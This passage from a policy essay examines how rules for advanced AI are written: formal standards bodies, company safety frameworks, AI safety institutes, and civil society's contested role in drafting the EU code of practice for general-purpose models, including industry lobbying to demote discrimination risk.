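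### Who writes the rules for advanced AI

OpenAI and several other developers of advanced models are largely absent from the formal standards bodies, according to the experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed. These companies have no tradition of committee work and little technical reason to start, because a chatbot works without a shared safety standard, whereas computers need common protocols to exchange data over the internet.

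The largest developers instead write their own safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Some of these companies also work together in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Roberts and Ziosi found that the Forum's technical reports often serve the same purpose as formal standards, and it produces them faster and in closer contact with developers. The Forum has no equivalent of a mirror committee through which a consumer group could take part.

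Several governments have set up institutes that test advanced models and write guidance on testing. Britain, the United States and Japan were the first, in 2023 and 2024, and the British one is now called the AI Security Institute. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) noted that these three had no regulatory powers. It also reported criticism that the institutes were close to industry and so specialised that they might neglect fairness and bias.

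The European Union has gone furthest towards binding rules. Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must meet documentation and copyright requirements, and providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". Legislators added general-purpose AI late in their negotiations and left these duties vague (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The European Commission therefore appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting of a code of practice, which it published on 10 July 2025. The final code has 40 measures, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025).

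Companies choose whether to sign the code. Signing doesn't prove that they comply with the Act, but the Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to show compliance. CSET, an American research centre on technology policy, thought the chapter on safety and security might shape what governments elsewhere expect of developers. The code is also the only one of these sets of rules that civil society helped to draft from the start.

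### How civil society took part in the EU code

The process was formally far more open than an ISO committee. Nearly 400 organisations joined, and none needed a national body's permission or had to pay for a seat on a mirror committee. In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed the model developers.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, gives a very different account. The Commission invited model providers to separate workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend and, according to the investigators' sources, never received the promised minutes. Fifteen of the companies on the reported invitation list, nearly half, were American.

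Civil society groups took part in working groups and large online plenaries. Participants submitted questions beforehand and voted on them, and officials usually answered the ten most popular. During meetings, participants could react with emojis but could not write comments or unmute themselves. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants but did not get one, so she wrote down the names on the screen and later looked them up to find possible allies. ISO experts, by contrast, can talk to other delegates over lunch, even after losing an argument.

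The investigators campaign against corporate lobbying and relied partly on anonymous sources, but the European Commission's own announcement supports their main point. When it published the third draft in March 2025, the Commission offered dedicated workshops to model providers and member states, and wrote that the chairs "plan to invite" civil society to another (European Commission, 2025). That workshop took place, but only minor changes were possible by then, according to Dinah van der Geest of the free speech organisation Article 19.

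Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, because the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society. Reporters Without Borders left the process. Others stayed because they feared the text would be weaker without them, though they knew their presence helped to legitimise it.

The campaigners also objected to the consultancies the Commission had hired to organise the process and prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). One of the firms, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award while it was working on the code. A professor of public management whom the Observatory consulted said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a problem for democratic reasons.

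The last stage was the least open. According to Nemitz and Oueslati's *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission gave a few leading American companies exclusive access to the latest text in June 2025. Paul Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati works for The Future Society, an NGO that took part. The human rights organisation WITNESS also criticised closed-door talks with industry in its assessment, *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, although it welcomed much of the result.

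### What changed between the drafts

The fight over discrimination is the easiest to follow from draft to draft. The second draft had a list of systemic risks that every provider of an advanced model had to assess, and a weaker list of additional risks to consider. "Large-scale, illegal discrimination" was on the mandatory list. Google and Microsoft asked for its removal in identical words, according to lobby papers obtained by the Observatory. The third draft moved it to an appendix of "other types of risk for potential consideration".

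Sixteen organisations and individuals objected in CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from signatories including the children's rights group 5Rights, Article 19 and the Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT). They answered three arguments for the change:

- The chairs wanted to make compliance easy by building on the safety frameworks that companies already used. The signatories replied that all but one of those frameworks made no serious attempt to deal with human rights.
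- Some people argued that harm to rights arises when a company builds a model into a product, so the product's maker should deal with it. The signatories replied that the way developers train a model also creates these risks, and that the Act gives model providers duties of their own.
- Others read the Act as covering only risks that come from a model's most advanced capabilities. The signatories cited lawmakers who had negotiated the Act and who rejected that reading.

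The third draft had also weakened the copyright rules. Providers no longer had to carry out "copyright due diligence" on data they obtained from others. They only had to make reasonable efforts to get adequate information about it.

The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) was a compromise. It dropped the optional appendix and made risks to fundamental rights one of five types that providers must consider when identifying systemic risks. Non-discrimination and privacy are among the examples they must draw on. But only four risks automatically count as systemic: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

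Suppose a developer finds that its model ranks women below equally qualified men. It has to put discrimination on its initial list of risks, then consider, among other things, whether the risk is "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models. Much simpler software has discriminated against job applicants for years, so the developer can argue that the risk isn't specific to those capabilities and take it off the list. It could not use that argument to remove biological weapons, because they are one of the four risks that must stay on the list.

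Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, said lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. He and four other members also accused the Commission of letting public transparency provisions be removed at the last minute. NGOs and lawmakers objected to the same change at about the same time, so the record doesn't show whose protest had an effect. The lawmakers had the advantage of having written the law the code was supposed to apply.

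### What Roberts and Ziosi learned from 50 interviews

Roberts and Ziosi asked whether formal standards bodies are suited to advanced AI, using harmful bias in large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as their test case. They interviewed people because there is little public information about who proposes standards and no public dataset on who adopts them. They did 50 interviews because their mix of standards writers, users and rivals was so varied that it took more than usual before new interviews stopped adding much.

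Marta Ziosi was also one of the vice-chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter, so she had helped build one of the alternatives to formal standards. The researchers don't claim that their findings on bias apply to every risk from advanced AI.

The interviewees said that companies have weak incentives to adopt AI standards, partly because so many organisations publish overlapping documents. They also said that a certificate for a language model may lose its value soon after the audit, because developers keep changing the model, and that there is no obvious customer who could insist on certification, because companies in every industry use these models. In forestry, by contrast, NGOs could put pressure on B&Q, which was well known and had a direct reason to care about timber.

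Many interviewees also doubted that standards bodies can settle questions of value. One cited the American four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate for one group below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate may indicate discrimination. The rule would not flag hiring software that selects 30 of every 100 men and 24 of every 100 equally qualified women, because the women's rate is exactly 80 per cent of the men's. The interviewee said that a system built to a standard based on this rule would be illegal to use in Britain. In one report, ISO and IEC avoided the difficulty by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy, which leaves open what counts as fair.

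One interviewee said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another thought a newcomer would need more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process. But some said that efforts to include more people had slowed the work, because new members reopened questions the committee had nearly agreed on.

Finally, ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to write, and the technology changes faster than that. Researchers know how to reduce bias in software that sorts people into categories, but they agree much less on what fairness means for a model that writes text on any subject. A committee that decides by consensus has trouble writing a standard on a question its own experts dispute.

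Roberts and Ziosi considered replacing the formal bodies, as newer organisations did for internet standards. They rejected this because companies needed internet protocols for their own products but have little reason to write strict safety rules without outside pressure. They also rejected a faster ISO procedure because it would weaken the careful process that gives ISO its reputation and would still be too slow. They advise standards bodies to concentrate on "trailing-edge" issues, where good practice is already established, and to write general rules on procedures and management. They recommend leaving the newest technical questions to business consortia and government institutes, working as partners of the standards bodies.

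This is sensible advice about speed, but following it would reduce civil society's influence. Suppose ISO requires developers to test a model for discriminatory answers and leaves the choice of test to a consortium. Someone would still have to decide which groups the test covers, in which languages, and how many bad answers are too many. Those decisions determine whom the standard protects, and they would be made in the consortium, where unions and consumer groups have no seats. Roberts and Ziosi recommend small long-term grants and better training for newcomers to standards committees, but neither would get these groups into the consortium.

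### Four conditions for the triadic strategy

Wood's account of how unions used the ILO to shape ISO 26000 implies that a weaker group can use this strategy under four conditions:

- The organisation writing the rule needs acceptance that it lacks.
- An outside organisation can supply that acceptance and already has agreed norms on the subject.
- The weaker group has an assured place in the outside organisation.
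- The rule-writer cannot easily go ahead alone.

ISO 26000 met all four conditions. ISO could count on customers for ISO 45001 whether or not the ILO approved, so the unions got less. NGOs had no guaranteed place in Ruggie's work on business and human rights. At the W3C, the companies could have developed their video technology elsewhere.

The results for advanced AI depend on the subject.

#### Monitoring of workers

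Suppose a warehouse company uses a general-purpose model to watch camera footage and write a daily note on each worker's pauses. The developer may not know about this use, and its safety framework is unlikely to cover it. It is also not among the four risks that the EU code covers automatically. Any shared rule would probably come from a formal committee such as SC 42 or ISO's committee on human resources.

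The ILO is the right ally for unions, but none of its treaties limits the tracking of workers by camera systems. ISO committees can publish standards without the ILO, and a warehouse can buy tracking software whether or not a standard exists.

Unions are therefore more likely to win rules on procedure than a limit on tracking. For example, they could ask employers to consult workers' representatives before installing a tracking system. That demand rests on existing ILO norms, and ISO 45001 already requires employers to consult workers about safety. A limit on tracking would first need a law, a collective agreement or a new ILO text.

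#### Discrimination

The interviewees' doubts about value judgements show that rule-writers lack acceptance here. Agreed norms do exist, because human rights treaties and many national laws forbid discrimination, but there is much less agreement on how to measure it, as the four-fifths rule illustrates. An outside organisation could therefore reject a draft that ignores discrimination more easily than it could prescribe a test.

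Unions have an assured place in the ILO for questions about hiring and pay, but groups that care about housing, policing or credit have no such place in the UN human rights office. In the dispute over the code, NGOs relied on the text of the AI Act and on members of the European Parliament. Lawmakers can add weight to NGOs' demands because the public elects them and they know what they meant the law to cover. But the Commission applies the law once it is passed, and the lawmakers' letter could not oblige the chairs to restore discrimination to the mandatory list.

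#### Loss of control and mass-casualty misuse

The code covers these risks more strictly than discrimination, although the conditions for the triadic strategy are much weaker. International treaties ban biological and chemical weapons, but no treaty sets out how much help a model may give someone who wants to make one. Governments also haven't agreed how much control people must keep over a model. These risks threaten everybody, so no organised group stands to lose from them in the way that workers stand to lose from a bad safety rule. The NGOs that work on these risks often have specialist staff, but expertise is a different claim to legitimacy from representing members.

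These risks probably reached the mandatory list because companies were already testing for several of them and leading scientists considered them serious. The chairs defended the third draft's list partly by arguing that it matched existing company frameworks. Civil society therefore didn't have to force the subject onto the agenda. The remaining dispute is over who decides how much risk is acceptable, and the code leaves that mostly to the companies. Each signatory sets its own criteria and must justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

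Campaigners could use the code's requirement that signatories keep their frameworks at least "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. If one developer adopted stricter controls on who can copy a model, NGOs could argue that the others have to catch up. They would need to persuade one company rather than a whole committee, much like the pressure on timber retailers. This approach would work only if the AI Office accepted the argument, and the rule could discourage companies from tightening their practice first.

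### Who could act as a booster

Several organisations could lend legitimacy to the people who write rules for advanced AI, but none offers everything the ILO brought to ISO 26000.

| Candidate | What it could offer | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| ILO | Labour conventions, and votes for unions | A limit on monitoring, and a formal role in SC 42 |
| UN human rights office | Human rights treaties and methods for reviewing standards | Votes for NGOs, and a formal role in SC 42 |
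| The Commission's AI Office | Power to enforce the AI Act | Independence from the need for companies' signatures |
| AI security institutes | Technical staff and government backing | Agreed limits on risk, and an assured place for civil society |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | A treaty and inspectors | Any remit beyond chemical weapons, and votes for NGOs |

AI safety institutes look like the most useful partners on loss of control and weapons, because they can test a company's claims. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, compared three groups of countries through which the institutes could work. A group of eleven like-minded signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, scored high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy. A worldwide group like SC 42 scored low on speed and expertise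 but high on legitimacy. A group built around the United States and China scored in the middle on speed and legitimacy.

Fort suggested that the like-minded group could write safety thresholds, since its members share values and accept similar levels of risk. That would give one of the most contested decisions to the group with the least legitimacy. By Wood's reasoning, such a group would need a booster more than any other, so civil society could have some influence by offering or withholding its support, though much would depend on whether the governments thought they needed it. Fort's ratings also mainly concern which countries take part, and a worldwide group could still include no unions.

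### What counts against transfer

Fast drafting limits every strategy that depends on joining a committee. The code took about ten months from the start of drafting to publication. One interviewee thought a newcomer needs longer than that to learn how ISO works. Groups that relied on one or two people to follow the code had short deadlines and sometimes had to request a speaking slot before they had seen the document under discussion.

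Few companies can build the most advanced models, so campaigners have fewer people to persuade, but each company has a great deal of power over the outcome. The Commission wanted the best-known developers to sign the code. A civil society representative told the Observatory that without their signatures it would be "a joke". Nemitz and Oueslati describe how companies used the threat of not signing to weaken the text. In February 2025, months before anyone could read the final version, Meta announced that it would not sign.

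Nothing stopped a company from leaving. Euronews (2025) reported 26 companies among the first signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it didn't have to follow the code on transparency and copyright. In September 2026, Meta was still not on the signatory list on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

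Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check what companies do after they sign. Signatories must give the AI Office full access to their safety frameworks, but the code protects confidential business information. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed public account of how a model fails a test on biological weapons could help someone misuse it. But an NGO that loses an argument during drafting also can't easily collect evidence for the next version.

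The signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to make sure they apply the code consistently. After ISO 26000 was published, unions and the ILO secured an advisory role for the ILO on labour questions. Civil society has no comparable role in the taskforce, although how an ambiguous clause is interpreted can matter as much as its wording.

### What counts in favour of transfer

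Companies could leave the code but would still be bound by the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that its own methods meet the Act's requirements equally well, which takes more work. Nemitz and Oueslati add that the Commission could adopt the code without the companies' signatures and make it the official way to assess compliance. They also expect American courts to treat a refusal to follow the code as evidence of negligence, which is much more speculative. Film companies faced no such pressure when they rejected EFF's covenant at the W3C, because the law already favored them.

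Another objection to private rule-making gets stronger as the subject becomes more political. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) object to a "democratic deficit" in which industry writes technical standards that contain decisions about values, but the public cannot hold industry to account for them. Jack Clark works for Anthropic, so this criticism comes from inside the industry. Hadfield and Clark propose that governments set the required results, such as hiring without unjustified differences between groups, and license private firms to check whether companies achieve them. Companies would have to hire one of these firms.

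Under such a system, civil society would argue about the required results in parliaments, where voters have some influence, rather than in technical committees. It would still need to watch the private regulators, since companies would prefer to hire a lenient one, just as forest owners could choose an easier label over FSC. Hadfield and Clark want governments to audit the private regulators, which would make the model safer than ordinary certification but would demand more of governments.

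Laws that require audits create a similar opening on a smaller scale. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 New York City law that bars employers from using automated tools in hiring decisions unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. It also describes a Colorado law that required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. By late 2025 a Colorado task force was working on changes to the law, with advice from affected businesses and consumer groups.

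An auditor needs a method, and an employer wants one that the city will accept. Whoever writes the method therefore needs a public authority's approval, which is closer to ISO's position in 2004 than anything in the Frontier Model Forum. Unions and civil rights groups could complain to the city about a weak method, or ask the council to specify which groups the audit must compare. But they would have to do this city by city and state by state, while the same model is sold everywhere.
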